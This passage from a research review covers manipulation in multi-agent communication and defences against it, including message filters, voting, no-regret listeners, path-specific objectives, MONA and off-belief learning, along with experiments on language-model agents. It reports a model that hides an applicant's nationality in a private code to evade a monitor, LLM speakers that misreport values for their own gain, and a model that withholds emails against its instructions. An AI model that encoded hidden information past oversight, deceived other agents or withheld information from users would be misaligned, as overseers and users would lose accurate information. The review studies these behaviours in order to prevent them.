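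In the landmark task in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), a listener trained with the paper's method still learned an effective policy when a quarter of its messages were replaced with zeros. This was probably because it could sense its own velocity and keep moving towards the same landmark. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that dropping messages during training helped most when little communication was available later, but the effect varied enough between tasks to need separate tuning for each.

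Some agents cope with missing messages without having trained for them. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), robots trained with every message present still reached their goals without collisions when communication was off for 75% of an episode, though performance fell at 95%. However, these robots planned only a short way ahead and kept revising their plans.

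All these tests concern missing messages, which a listener can handle much more easily than misleading ones. A landmark listener trained with dropout moves to the middle when it receives nothing, but it has still learned to act on any symbol it does receive, so a false one does as much harm as it would without dropout. Piazza and colleagues' unpenalised predators showed the same gap, succeeding 84% of the time in silence and never with competitive messages.

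### Checking messages and outvoting them

A filter is meant to catch false messages before they reach the policy. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) describes one that combines a detector, which picks out an abnormal message, with a reconstructor, which estimates what the message should have been. The cooperating agents train first, then an attacker, and then the filter trains against that attacker. Replacing the reconstructor's output with random messages largely removed the filter's benefit, as did choosing at random which message to repair.

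In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), the listener scores each action from its own observation, then adds the scores from each message, multiplied by a weight. It checks messages against that observation and lowers the weight of any that seem unreliable. The lower a message's weight, the less it can raise the probability of the action to which it gives the highest score.

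Checks like these work only if what the speaker reports overlaps with what the listener knows. All three symbols fit the landmark listener's observation equally well, so the listener can't check the privileged information that makes the speaker useful.

Several speakers can give a listener overlapping information, which can limit the effect of bad messages. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) train a listener to act on a small random subset of its messages. After training, the listener works out an action for every subset of that size, then takes the most common action if actions are discrete, or the median if they are numbers such as a speed. The method assumes that fewer than half of the messages are bad, but those can contain anything.

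Suppose eight speakers each send one message, and the listener considers the messages in pairs and gets one vote from each pair. If two speakers are hostile, 15 of the 28 pairs contain only honest messages and 13 contain at least one bad message. An action with 14 or more votes must therefore have the support of at least one honest pair. A listener that takes the median is also protected, because most pairs are honest. If the honest pairs recommend speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the listener's speed will be in that range.

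Larger subsets let the listener combine more information but are easier to contaminate. With eight speakers, the median has the following guarantee.

| Messages in each subset | Number of subsets | Hostile speakers the median can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 |

For discrete actions, Sun and colleagues also prove that if the winning action always has enough votes, hostile messages can't reduce the listener's total reward below the lowest it could get from subsets of honest messages. That minimum may still be low if individual speakers know little.

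The experiments used pairs in a food-collecting game with nine agents and an inventory task with ten. With one or two attackers, rewards stayed close to their level without an attack. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but the method still beat ordinary training and training against a learned attacker. Under strong attacks, agents trained with either of those alternatives sometimes did worse than agents that couldn't communicate.

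*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) addresses teams that rely too heavily on a few channels. Its method trains agents against attacks so that they spread their communication more evenly. When the method was added to an existing protocol, T2MAC, agents had a win rate of 60.4% under attack. According to *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), defences that identify malicious messages typically add communication stages, so both training and deployment take more resources.

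Voting doesn't protect a listener from a lone speaker, because it works only if fewer than half of the messages are bad, and with one message that means none can be. The professor and the landmark speaker are both lone speakers, as is any speaker that alone knows something the listener needs.

### Listeners that learn without regret

A listener facing a single speaker can still learn from results. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, by Tao Lin and Yiling Chen, shows that when the listener learns only from past rounds, how much the speaker can gain depends on which mistakes the listener's learning rule eliminates.

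Consider *T* rounds. In round *t* the state is *s*ₜ, the message is *m*ₜ and the listener takes action *a*ₜ. Its regret is how much more it could have expected to earn by following some fixed rule *d*, which assigns one action to each message:

E[Σₜ (*r*(*s*ₜ, *d*(*m*ₜ)) − *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ))].

With a no-regret listener, the per-round average of this total falls to zero as *T* grows, for every rule *d* and every strategy of the speaker. A no-swap-regret listener meets a stricter test, which replaces *d*(*m*ₜ) with *d*(*m*ₜ, *a*ₜ) so that the alternative rule can also depend on the action the listener chose, as in "whenever I received symbol 1 and stayed out, I should have bought."

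Lin and Chen prove that a speaker using one fixed scheme can get close to the persuasion optimum against any no-regret listener, without promising to stick to that scheme. If the listener also has no swap regret, the speaker can beat that optimum by at most a constant times the listener's average swap regret. This holds even if the speaker knows the listener's algorithm and changes its scheme every round.

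The theorem requires the speaker's rewards to be bounded and every state to have a positive probability that stays the same from round to round. Each of the listener's actions must be strictly best under some belief, and there must be enough rounds. The listener must also have no private information, which excludes the employer with its own test. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on related games in which the player in the speaker's role could exploit even a no-swap-regret learner that had private information.

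Ordinary no-regret listeners can be much easier to exploit. In an example adapted from Lin and Chen's proof, a price is equally likely to rise or fall. An adviser knows which will happen, and an investor chooses among three actions.

| Investor's action | Investor's reward if the price falls | Investor's reward if it rises | Adviser's reward if it falls | Adviser's reward if it rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
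| Bet on a fall | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The adviser wants the investor to stay out when the price rises. But the investor will buy if it knows that a rise is more likely than a fall, so an adviser that commits to a scheme can get an average reward of at most 0.

Now suppose the investor learns by keeping, for each symbol, a running total of what each action would have earned, and almost always takes the action with the highest total. Several standard no-regret algorithms behave this way. For 2,000 rounds, the adviser sends symbol 1 before a fall and symbol 2 before a rise. The investor learns to bet on a fall after symbol 1, where that action has a total of 100, and to buy after symbol 2, where buying has a total of 1,000.

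The adviser then swaps the symbols for another 2,000 rounds. After about 100 rises, the investor stops betting on a fall when it sees symbol 1. Buying still has a total of about −900, so the investor stays out for the remaining 900 rises and the adviser collects 1,800. After symbol 2, the investor keeps buying before every fall, because its losses take the whole period to cancel its earlier profits.

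The adviser averages 0.45 per round, well above the persuasion optimum of 0. The investor's gains and losses sum to 0. No fixed response to the two symbols would have earned more, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 900, because it would have earned 900 more by buying in the rounds where it received symbol 1 but stayed out. A no-swap-regret listener would have corrected this mistake.

The investor did no worse than it would have done without the adviser. In general, a no-regret listener can't do noticeably worse over many rounds than it would without messages, because one of the fixed rules in the definition ignores the messages and always takes the action that is best without them. Plain no-regret learning therefore rules out lasting manipulation, as defined here, when these conditions hold. Eliminating swap regret also limits the speaker's gain, but only to the persuasion optimum,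 which in the letter game still leaves the employer with nothing.

Such listeners are easy to build when messages and actions are few, because the designer can run a separate learning algorithm for each message, much like the table-based listeners that were immune to useless messages. The guaranteed limit on total regret then grows with the square root of the number of messages, so quadrupling the vocabulary doubles it. A smaller vocabulary therefore helps the listener learn what each message is worth. These guarantees generally don't extend to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, or to any listener whose training has stopped.

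### What protection costs

A limit that applies equally to all messages restricts helpful ones as much as harmful ones. Suppose the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and a message can shift at most 0.1 of the listener's probability from some actions to others. Then the most a false message can lower the listener's expected reward at that step, or a true one can raise it, is 0.1.

Partial caution does little for the landmark listener. If it goes where the symbol points with probability *f* and otherwise walks to the middle, it gains *f*/3 when the symbol is right and loses 2*f*/3 when it is wrong, compared with having no channel. Halving *f* halves both the gain and the loss, so the listener does best to follow every symbol if the speaker lies less than a third of the time, and none if the speaker lies more often.

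To do better, the listener needs a way to tell good messages from bad ones, such as checking them against other speakers' messages, its own observations or a record of past results. Without one, a constraint that stops messages from changing the listener's behavior also stops it from benefiting from the good ones.

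## Which constraints on the speaker or the protocol remove the reason to steer?

A designer who also trains the speaker, or who decides how agents interpret messages, doesn't have to rely on the listener's caution. A speaker learns to steer because its message changes the listener's action, the action changes the speaker's reward, and training reinforces the message. The designer can break this chain by training messages on something other than reward, by leaving the listener's response out of the speaker's reward, or by fixing how the listener interprets symbols. Giving both agents the same reward leaves the chain intact, but rewards the speaker only for steering that also raises the listener's reward.

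### Messages that describe what the speaker sees

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, train messages to describe the speaker's own observation. (This is not the team that studied the professor's letters.) Each agent has an image encoder, a network that turns the pixels it sees into a list of numbers called features. A second network compresses the features into a short message of discrete symbols, and a third tries to rebuild the features from the message alone. The last two form an autoencoder, and training reduces the squared difference between the original features *x* and the rebuilt ones *x̂*(*m*):

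‖*x* − *x̂*(*m*)‖².

The other agents receive the message one step later, combine it with what they see, and choose their moves with a policy that learns from reward.

The listener's action doesn't appear in this loss, so the loss for each message would stay the same even if the designer replaced the listener with one that did the opposite of whatever it heard. A professor trained on this loss, with one symbol to describe whether a candidate is strong, would use it honestly no matter how much he gained from each hire.

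Reward can still affect which features the speaker has available to describe. The image encoder also feeds the agent's own policy, and Lin and colleagues train it on the reward and the reconstruction loss together. They don't mention blocking the reward gradient from the encoder. But no gradient passes between agents, so training never favours a message because of how another agent responds to it.

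They tested the method on three cooperative tasks. In the photo game, each of two agents sees a photo and has five steps to tell the other which of ten classes the photo belongs to. In the door task, two agents must open a red door before a blue one, and each sees only the cells around it. In the search task, three agents look for a goal on a larger grid and finish sooner if the first to see it tells the others.

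| How the agents learn to send messages | Photo game, average reward | Door task, average reward | Search task, average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| From reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| From reward, with the bonuses of Eccles and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| By describing what they see | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

Lin and colleagues also tried adding a message policy, trained on reward, on top of the autoencoder. Results got worse in the photo game and the door task and stayed about the same in the search task. Neither longer training nor alternating between the two objectives helped. They suspect that the updates conflict when speaking and listening both depend on trial and error.

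These messages still had a strong influence. In the door task, one cluster of messages coincided with the red door being open, and the partner's actions became much less random as soon as that door opened. The message describes a door, but it affects the partner much like the command "open the blue one now". The method removes the speaker's reward for having this effect.

### Speakers with nothing to gain

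In those tasks the agents shared a goal, so the results don't show how a speaker would behave without a shared goal. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested speakers that gain nothing from informing anyone. Their method also keeps the reward gradient entirely out of the networks that produce messages. Each agent learns to reconstruct its own observation from all the agents' messages together.

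In their simplest game, the correct answer is left or right, and only one of two agents sees it. Each agent gets 1 for choosing correctly and loses 0.1 otherwise. The informed agent always earns 1, whatever it tells the other, and an uninformed agent that guesses averages 0.45. Pairs that learned messages from reward did no better than pairs without a channel, but pairs that learned them by reconstruction earned a combined reward close to the maximum of 2.

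In a second task, much like the landmark task, a speaker that can't move and never earns reward sees where treasure lies on a 4-by-4 grid, and the listener has to dig in the right cell. Again, reconstruction produced useful messages and reward did not. Replacing the messages with random ones or zeros after training sharply reduced performance, so the listener was using them.

*Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) extended the method to speakers with a world model, a network that tracks past observations and predicts what comes next. In a version of the treasure task, the listener earned about 40 per episode with the paper's better message format, compared with about 7 with the 2025 method, less than 1 for the same kind of agent with no channel, and 54 when the agents shared observations. The paper did not analyse the messages' content, so they might describe the treasure's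 location or be closer to directions.

*Latent Telepathy* (2026) goes further in separating messages from reward, closing the gap that the shared image encoder leaves open. Its robots send the output of a perception network that is trained without labels and fixed before any policy exists. Reward trains only how the listener interprets these messages.

None of these speakers stood to gain by misleading the listener. The experiments show that a speaker can inform the listener without being rewarded for it, but they don't test whether descriptions stay honest when the rest of the speaker's network learns from a conflicting reward.

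### How honest descriptions can still mislead

A speaker that describes everything it sees can still choose what to observe. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does this by choosing the investigation. The professor could likewise set an exam that every strong candidate and half of the weak ones pass. If he then reports every result faithfully, the employer hires two thirds of the candidates and earns nothing, the same outcome as under the professor's best policy for writing letters.

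A learning speaker could discover this strategy through its movements. In the door and search tasks, reward trains how the agents move. If a speaker earns more when the listener hears about blue landmarks, training will reinforce walking to places where it sees blue ones, even if its messages are trained only on reconstruction.

Short messages also force the speaker to leave things out, and the reconstruction loss doesn't depend on what the listener needs. Suppose the speaker sees whether the goal is on the left or right, coded as −1 or 1, and whether the light is dim or bright, coded as −3 or 3. All four combinations are equally likely, and the message has one bit. Reporting the goal leaves an average squared error of 9 from the light, while reporting the light leaves an error of only 1 from the goal. The speaker therefore learns to report the light, which is of no use to the listener. Lin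 and colleagues acknowledge that their agents indiscriminately describe what they see and may fail when they need to be selective.

The speaker can also be wrong, especially if it reports predictions. A listener that has learned to trust accurate descriptions is vulnerable if another speaker takes over the channel, as Blumenkamp and Prorok's cooperating agents were. Lin and colleagues warn that adversaries could use such a channel to lie, and call for keeping adversaries out or finding counter-strategies.

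### Leaving the listener's response out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, still train the agent on reward but change which effects of an action count towards it. They call a part of the world delicate, such as a user's preferences, if it is hard to write a good reward for it and an agent could easily harm it on purpose. Their objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, they use a simulator to work out what the action would earn if the delicate part developed as it would after some default action.

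In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay put whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to the person's position even though it has no reason to change it.

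The landmark task can illustrate the same idea, though this example is not one of their experiments. The causal path runs from the speaker's message to the listener's move to the speaker's reward. Suppose the speaker gets 1 if the listener reaches the goal and a bonus of 2 if the listener ends up at blue. The goal is red, and the listener goes wherever the symbol points. Without a message, the listener walks to the middle by default, and the speaker gets nothing.

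| Message when the goal is red | Ordinary reward | Reward with the whole path removed | Reward with only the path to the bonus removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Blue" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Green" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary speaker learns to say "blue". Removing the whole path from message to reward gives every message the same reward, so the speaker has no reason to mislead or inform the listener. Removing only the path to the bonus makes honesty the best choice. But this requires the designer to know which part of the reward creates the conflict, and it amounts to training the speaker only on the part it shares with the listener.

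Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found both the benefit and the drawback in small games. In one, the speaker is strong nine times in ten, and an opponent wants to attack it only when it is weak. The opponent sees whether the speaker defends or retreats before deciding whether to attack. The speaker gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for retreating when weak or defending when strong. With ordinary training, a weak speaker bluffs by defending, which earns 2 instead of 1. When training removes the path through the opponent's decision, retreating counts for 1 and defending for 0, so the weak speaker retreats and reveals its weakness.

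The method works there because retreating, unlike cheap talk, has value in itself. In the other game, the listener bets on one of three numbers that only the speaker sees. The speaker gains when the bet is right, but in one round in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. When the path was removed, the speaker learned nothing and the listener got no information.

Sahbane and colleagues instead used a shield, and got honest reports in both games. The shield accepts a new policy only if a check finds no situation in which the speaker intentionally gives the listener a false belief. The speaker still has a reason to inform the listener, but the check goes through every possible situation, treats the listener's policy as fixed and needs a safe policy to start from. The check may become impractical in larger games.

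Path-specific objectives also require the designer to draw the causal graph and usually to have a simulator, because experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects over several time steps. An agent can still influence others after its incentive to do so is removed. In a simulated recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

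In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent at each step only on that step's immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. That judgement must not depend on what actually happens afterwards, so a speaker trained this way gains nothing from a listener's response in a later step.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model rewrites a loan application and then decides whether to accept it. A monitor looks for mentions of the applicant's nationality, which helps predict how the loan will perform. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hide the nationality in the rewritten text for its own later use, in a private code where it was both speaker and listener.

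The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer. This is a serious problem when the speaker has privileged information, because an overseer that can't see the goal's colour can't tell whether "red" is honest. Farquhar and colleagues also accept a possible loss of performance, since agents won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

### Refusing to learn a private code

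Another approach changes how agents interpret one another. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) starts from the card game Hanabi, in which players see their partners' cards but not their own, and give one another hints about colour or number. A hint that a card is green guarantees that it is green. If partners have learned to give colour hints only for cards that are safe to play, "green" also means "play this card", so the hint becomes a command even though the players share one score.

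Off-belief learning prevents this at its first level. An agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, had chosen them. It still assumes that everyone will act well from now on. If π₀ sends message *m* with the same probability π₀(*m*) in every state, the listener's belief after the message is

P(*s* | *m*) = P(*s*) π₀(*m*) / Σₛ′ P(*s*′) π₀(*m*) = P(*s*).

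The symbol does not change the listener's belief about the state, so the listener has no reason to respond differently to different symbols, no matter how consistently the actual speaker uses them.

Hu and colleagues show the effect in a small game with a shared reward. The speaker sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. It can signal with a light bulb, end the game for a reward of 1, or take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that the listener sees the pet too. The listener then either guesses, gaining 10 if right and losing 10 if wrong, or declines to guess for a reward of 0.5.

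Agents trained together in the usual way agree on a code for the bulb and earn 10. But some pairs use "on" for the dog and others for the cat, so agents from different pairs earn 10 if their codes match and −10 if they don't. With off-belief learning, the listener treats the bulb as random. Guessing would then earn 0 on average, so the listener takes the 0.5 instead. The speaker does better by removing the barrier, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner trained the same way.

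That safety reduces the reward to half of what a matched pair could earn with the bulb. In the landmark task, where the speaker has only arbitrary symbols, it removes the entire benefit of the channel. The loss is smaller in Hanabi because the rules guarantee that hints are true. First-level agents averaged 20.9 points out of 25 and scored almost the same with independently trained partners as with their own.

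Hu and colleagues recover most of the loss by repeating the procedure. A second-level agent interprets actions as if a first-level agent had chosen them, so it expects hints to be useful as well as true. By the fourth level, agents scored 24.1 with their own partners and 23.8 with independently trained ones, compared with 24.0 and 2.5 for an older method. Hints can become commands again at these higher levels, but their meaning follows from a known policy rather than from chance conventions of one training run.

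Ignoring the speaker's reasons creates a different weakness. Hu and colleagues studied only games with a shared reward, but the letter game shows what could go wrong when interests conflict. Suppose 300 candidates each take two exams. The 100 strong candidates pass both, and the 200 weak ones each have an independent 40% chance of passing each exam. The professor can show the employer one genuine result per candidate.

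An employer that assumes the professor shows a randomly chosen result expects a pass from all 100 strong candidates and 80 weak ones, so it hires everyone with a pass. But the professor shows a pass whenever a candidate has one, and 64% of the weak candidates do. The employer hires 100 strong and 128 weak candidates and loses 28, when it could have earned 0 by ignoring the professor. The professor has manipulated the employer without making a false statement. An employer that considered the professor's motive would see that a pass is weak evidence and hire nobody.

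*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the levels of off-belief learning, a method for preventing conventions, to find where trained agents rely on them. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that agents without arbitrary conventions still need a way to coordinate on one of several interchangeable objects, like the three landmarks. It gives the agents a signal based on shared attention, which can single out one object without a code agreed in advance.

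### What a shared reward leaves unsolved

If the speaker and listener always receive the same reward, the speaker can't gain at the listener's expense and has a reason to inform it. Yoshida and Taniguchi changed their left-or-right game so that both agents earned 1 only if both chose correctly. Speakers trained on reward had been useless when they had nothing to gain, but now they learned to communicate. They still learned more slowly than speakers trained by reconstruction and ended with a lower reward.

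A shared reward doesn't stop the speaker from giving commands, as "green" in Hanabi and the landmarks hiding gold or silver show. It also doesn't protect the listener from the speaker's mistakes. Suppose the landmark speaker misreads the goal's colour 5% of the time during training. The listener learns to follow every symbol and averages a reward of −0.05. If the speaker's camera later deteriorates and half of its symbols are wrong, a listener that has stopped learning averages −0.5, worse than the −1/3 it would get by walking to the middle. The speaker gets the same low reward, but it can't correct the problem if it can't detect the fault.

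"Shared reward" can also mean that every agent trains on the team's total. If a message raises one listener's individual reward by 3 and lowers another's by 1, the total rises by 2, and the speaker learns to send it. The second listener's individual reward is lower than it would be without the channel, although its training reward has gone up.

### What each constraint requires

These methods differ in which agent the designer has to train and in what they leave the speaker able to do.

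| Constraint | What the designer must control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Messages describe observations | How the speaker's messages learn | Selective observation, omissions and errors |
| The path through the listener is removed | The speaker's objective, with a model of what happens by default | Accidental influence, or no useful messages |
| The listener assumes a fixed speaker policy | How the listener learns | Selective disclosure of true facts, and lost coordination |
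| Both agents share a reward | The speaker's reward | Mistaken commands |

Only the fixed interpretation works without access to the speaker's training. A listener can refuse to learn a code no matter who sends the symbols, but then it learns nothing from the channel unless the environment guarantees some facts. The other three constraints offer no protection against a speaker that someone else trained differently, and a listener can't tell from a single message how the speaker learned to send it.

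A designer who controls the speaker can combine two methods. Keeping rewards that depend on the listener's response out of message training removes the speaker's motive to mislead, and training the messages by reconstruction gives them content. The speaker in the treasure task already works this way, because it earns no reward and only describes what it sees. If the speaker can move, the designer would also have to leave the listener's response out of the reward that trains its movements. Otherwise, it could still learn to look only where reporting the truth increases its reward. And if the designer trained many such speakers and kept the ones that earned the most, selection could favour steering even though no individual speaker had learned to steer for reward.

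## Do language-model agents steer one another in the same way?

Agents built from large language models don't have to learn a code from reward, because they start with human language. A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of human text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. To turn it into an agent, a program gives it a prompt, which is text containing its role, goal, observations and incoming messages, and carries out the action the model writes in reply.

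Language-model agents already share a language when they first interact, so a listener can interpret "go to the red landmark" before it has earned any reward. It follows requests because its general training favoured doing so, whereas the landmark listener followed symbol 2 only because that had earned it reward. A new speaker can therefore influence a language model before the model has any evidence that this speaker's requests are worth following.

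### Orders and information in one stream

The standard language-model architecture does not separate instructions from information. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that a model processes every word in its prompt through the same mechanism, whether it comes from a user's instruction or a retrieved document. The model has to tell the two apart by cues such as position and formatting.

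*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) therefore treats every message as having an instruction part, which is the behaviour it asks for, and a data part, which the model processes without acting on it. What counts as each depends on context. "The report is due at noon" is a fact when it appears in an email that an agent has to summarise, and an order when it comes from the agent's manager. These two readings lead to different actions, whereas Revere would have done the same thing under either reading of the lantern.

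This ambiguity can cause errors even when nobody is trying to steer the model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies harmless text that looks like an instruction, such as a to-do note left in a document. It reports that larger models are less robust to such distractions.

Some designers create a chain of command on purpose. In *COOP²* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, one agent's prompt makes it the leader, and the other agents' prompts tell them to wait for its directives and follow them. The feudal worker needed a reward for reaching each subgoal, but these followers get only a written instruction. Presenting an agent as an authority may be enough to make others follow it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues presented one agent in a chain this way, and later agents consistently dropped plans that met the relevant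 standards in favour of that agent's plan.

Language models also phrase much of what they say as orders. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of one model, Llama 3.2, play every role in 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few impostors secretly kill their crewmates and the survivors meet to vote on whom to eject. Another model, Gemini, classed 98% of the 34,882 things the players said at meetings as directives, such as a proposal to check a particular room next.

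These are worded as commands but may not have that effect. How much the agents talked had little or no effect on whether the crew won. The crew won somewhat more often when directives made up a larger share of the talk, but Milkowski and Weninger did not replay meetings with different messages, so they can't show whether any directive changed a vote.

### A speaker that swaps the values

In Huang and colleagues' grid experiment, the speaker's prompt gave it privileged information and a goal of its own. In each of four rounds, a coordinator named several cells of a grid, each worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. The speaker saw the true values and passed the cells on to a listener that did not see the values. The listener chose a cell, and the speaker then took one of those left. Both were told to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

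Over eight runs, the speaker misreported 72 of 128 values, or 56%, and every run included false reports. It most often turned a 2 into a 1 or a 1 into a 2. The table shows the cells each agent took in one run.

| Round | Listener's cell, as reported | Listener's cell, true value | Speaker's cell, as reported | Speaker's cell, true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
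| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The listener always picked the cell reported as 2, which was really worth 1, and left the cell that was worth 2 for the speaker. The four cells were worth −1, 0, 1 and 2 in every round of this run, so it is easy to work out what would have happened otherwise.

| | Speaker's points | Listener's points | Team's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports, as in the run | 8 | 4 | 12 |
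| Honest reports | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Listener picks one of the four cells at random | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The false reports advanced the speaker's second goal without hurting its first, because the team's total is 12 either way. The listener also did better than it would have by guessing, so both sides gained and this run isn't manipulation as defined here. As with the professor's letters, the speaker took most of what honesty would have given the listener. The speaker would have scored less by being honest than by having no channel, so it had a strong reason to distort the values.

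All eight runs used the same goals, so the 56% may include values that the model would have got wrong even without an incentive. But simple error probably doesn't explain the run in the table, because each of its eight false values either raised the 1 or lowered the 2.

### Advisers that add their bias to the truth

A conflict of interest doesn't always lead to such careful distortion. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as speakers in the line game, where the speaker wants the listener to stop a distance *b* to the right of the goal. Theory predicts vague codes, and the agents that Condorelli and Furlan trained on reward used codes close to the best of these.

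The language models instead stated the goal's position and added *b*. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. When *b* was 0.12, the messages carried about 82% of the information in a fully revealing code, compared with 18% in the best equilibrium. (Both averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which too often ignored the required format.) Prompting the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

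Some models were able to send vaguer messages. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the best equilibrium, the reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other models did so in at most 0.5%.

Adding *b* is only the first step of the escalation that, in theory, makes an exact code unstable. Each model answered without seeing a listener react, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have exaggerated more. A statistical procedure stood in for the listener and learned to subtract *b*, so the exaggeration gained the speaker nothing.

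A listener that believed every report would stop at the speaker's preferred point. With *b* at 0.12, it would lose about 0.014, less than the 0.035 it would lose on average in the best equilibrium. Openness by the models therefore helps even a naive listener in this game, as long as the models don't start to exaggerate more.

Language models can also be sceptical listeners without any training for it. In *Verification Required* (2026), a listener became more pessimistic when the speaker's information became less credible. The models that did best as speakers tended to do badly as listeners.

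### How results vary with task and role

A model that distorts information in one task may be fairly honest in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks. They define manipulation more broadly than this report does, as distorting, withholding or structuring information in a way that undermines an informed decision.

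They ranked the models by how much each manipulated when its prompt permitted it, and compared the rankings across five of the tasks. The average correlation between the rankings for two tasks was only 0.055. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative as a seller.

Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, the incentives and how much manipulation would help. In the sales task, where a seller answered five factual questions about a product, they varied this last factor through the product's quality, since the seller had most to hide when the product was defective. It had the largest effect on how misleading the answers were, and it also mattered most in the debate and on a committee that rated candidates.

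In a bargaining task, incentives mattered most. Two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to the values they stated. If both valued the tokens at 10 but one said 40, that agent would get 80 tokens instead of 50. When overstating carried a 250-point penalty, more than an agent could gain by doing it, the five reasoning models almost stopped. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in the group without built-in reasoning, barely changed its behavior.

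In four of the tasks, the incentive mostly restated a goal the agent already had, for instance as a performance metric, and had little effect. Zaman and colleagues conclude that an incentive in a prompt does little unless it changes the task's payoffs. They warn that effect sizes aren't directly comparable across tasks, so the comparison is rough. But their conclusion fits the advisers in the line game, whose behaviour changed little when they were told to maximise their payoff. The penalty in the bargaining task worked even without training, since the models could calculate that lying would lower their payoff.

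Some roles let an agent steer by choosing what its listener sees. In the sixth task, an agent sorted a user's email under a hidden instruction that messages on one topic would count against its performance. Claude Opus 4.7 withheld almost nothing from the user, regardless of the rest of its prompt. When the prompt permitted manipulation, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of wrongly withholding messages was 72 percentage points higher for that topic than for other messages. The gap was still 20 points when the prompt prohibited it from ever letting the topic affect how it handled a message.

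Role made less difference in Among Us. Statements of fact, which include denials and explanations, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what the crew said. This gap is hard to interpret because Gemini labeled each utterance three times, and only 41% of utterances got the same label every time.

Of the utterances classed as deceptive, 91% were vague or evasive and only 2% were false. No kind of deception reliably predicted who won. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but not vagueness. The result may not extend to other models or tasks, since Llama 3.2 dates from 2024 and the speaker on Huang and colleagues' grid lied about more than half of the values.

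### Searching for better prompts

All these experiments gave the speaker a goal but did not then adjust its behaviour to reach that goal more often. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, added such an adjustment without changing any model's weights. They had language models play the letter game in prose, with a written description of each student and a full letter in place of a symbol.

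An algorithm searches for prompts that earn each side more, such as prompts that set the letter's tone or level of detail. It keeps a pool of prompts for each side and works out how often that side should use each one. A language model then proposes a prompt that would do better against the other side's current mix, and the algorithm adds it to the pool. The search stops when it finds no new prompts for either side.

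The theory's two main conditions, commitment and the extended obedience constraint, also take a new form. For commitment, the employer's prompt includes the parts of the professor's prompt that shape the letters. The extended obedience constraint is again a penalty on the professor's reward, but it cannot be summed over every possible description of a student, so the method estimates it from the current student and one alternative action. The method chooses that action by prompting a language model to predict what the employer is likely to do.

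In the letter game, a courtroom game and a game about police patrols, the search found strategies similar to the theoretical solutions. The speaker learned when to tell the whole truth and when to hide or misstate it. As in the earlier experiments with small networks, removing the obedience penalty greatly changed how often the speaker lied.

Removing commitment had little effect, although theory predicts that a professor who can't commit will write letters that carry no information. Li and colleagues suggest that the need for a good reputation can replace an explicit promise. Another possibility is that a language model gives a glowing letter some credit simply because of what the words mean, which would keep letters from losing all influence.

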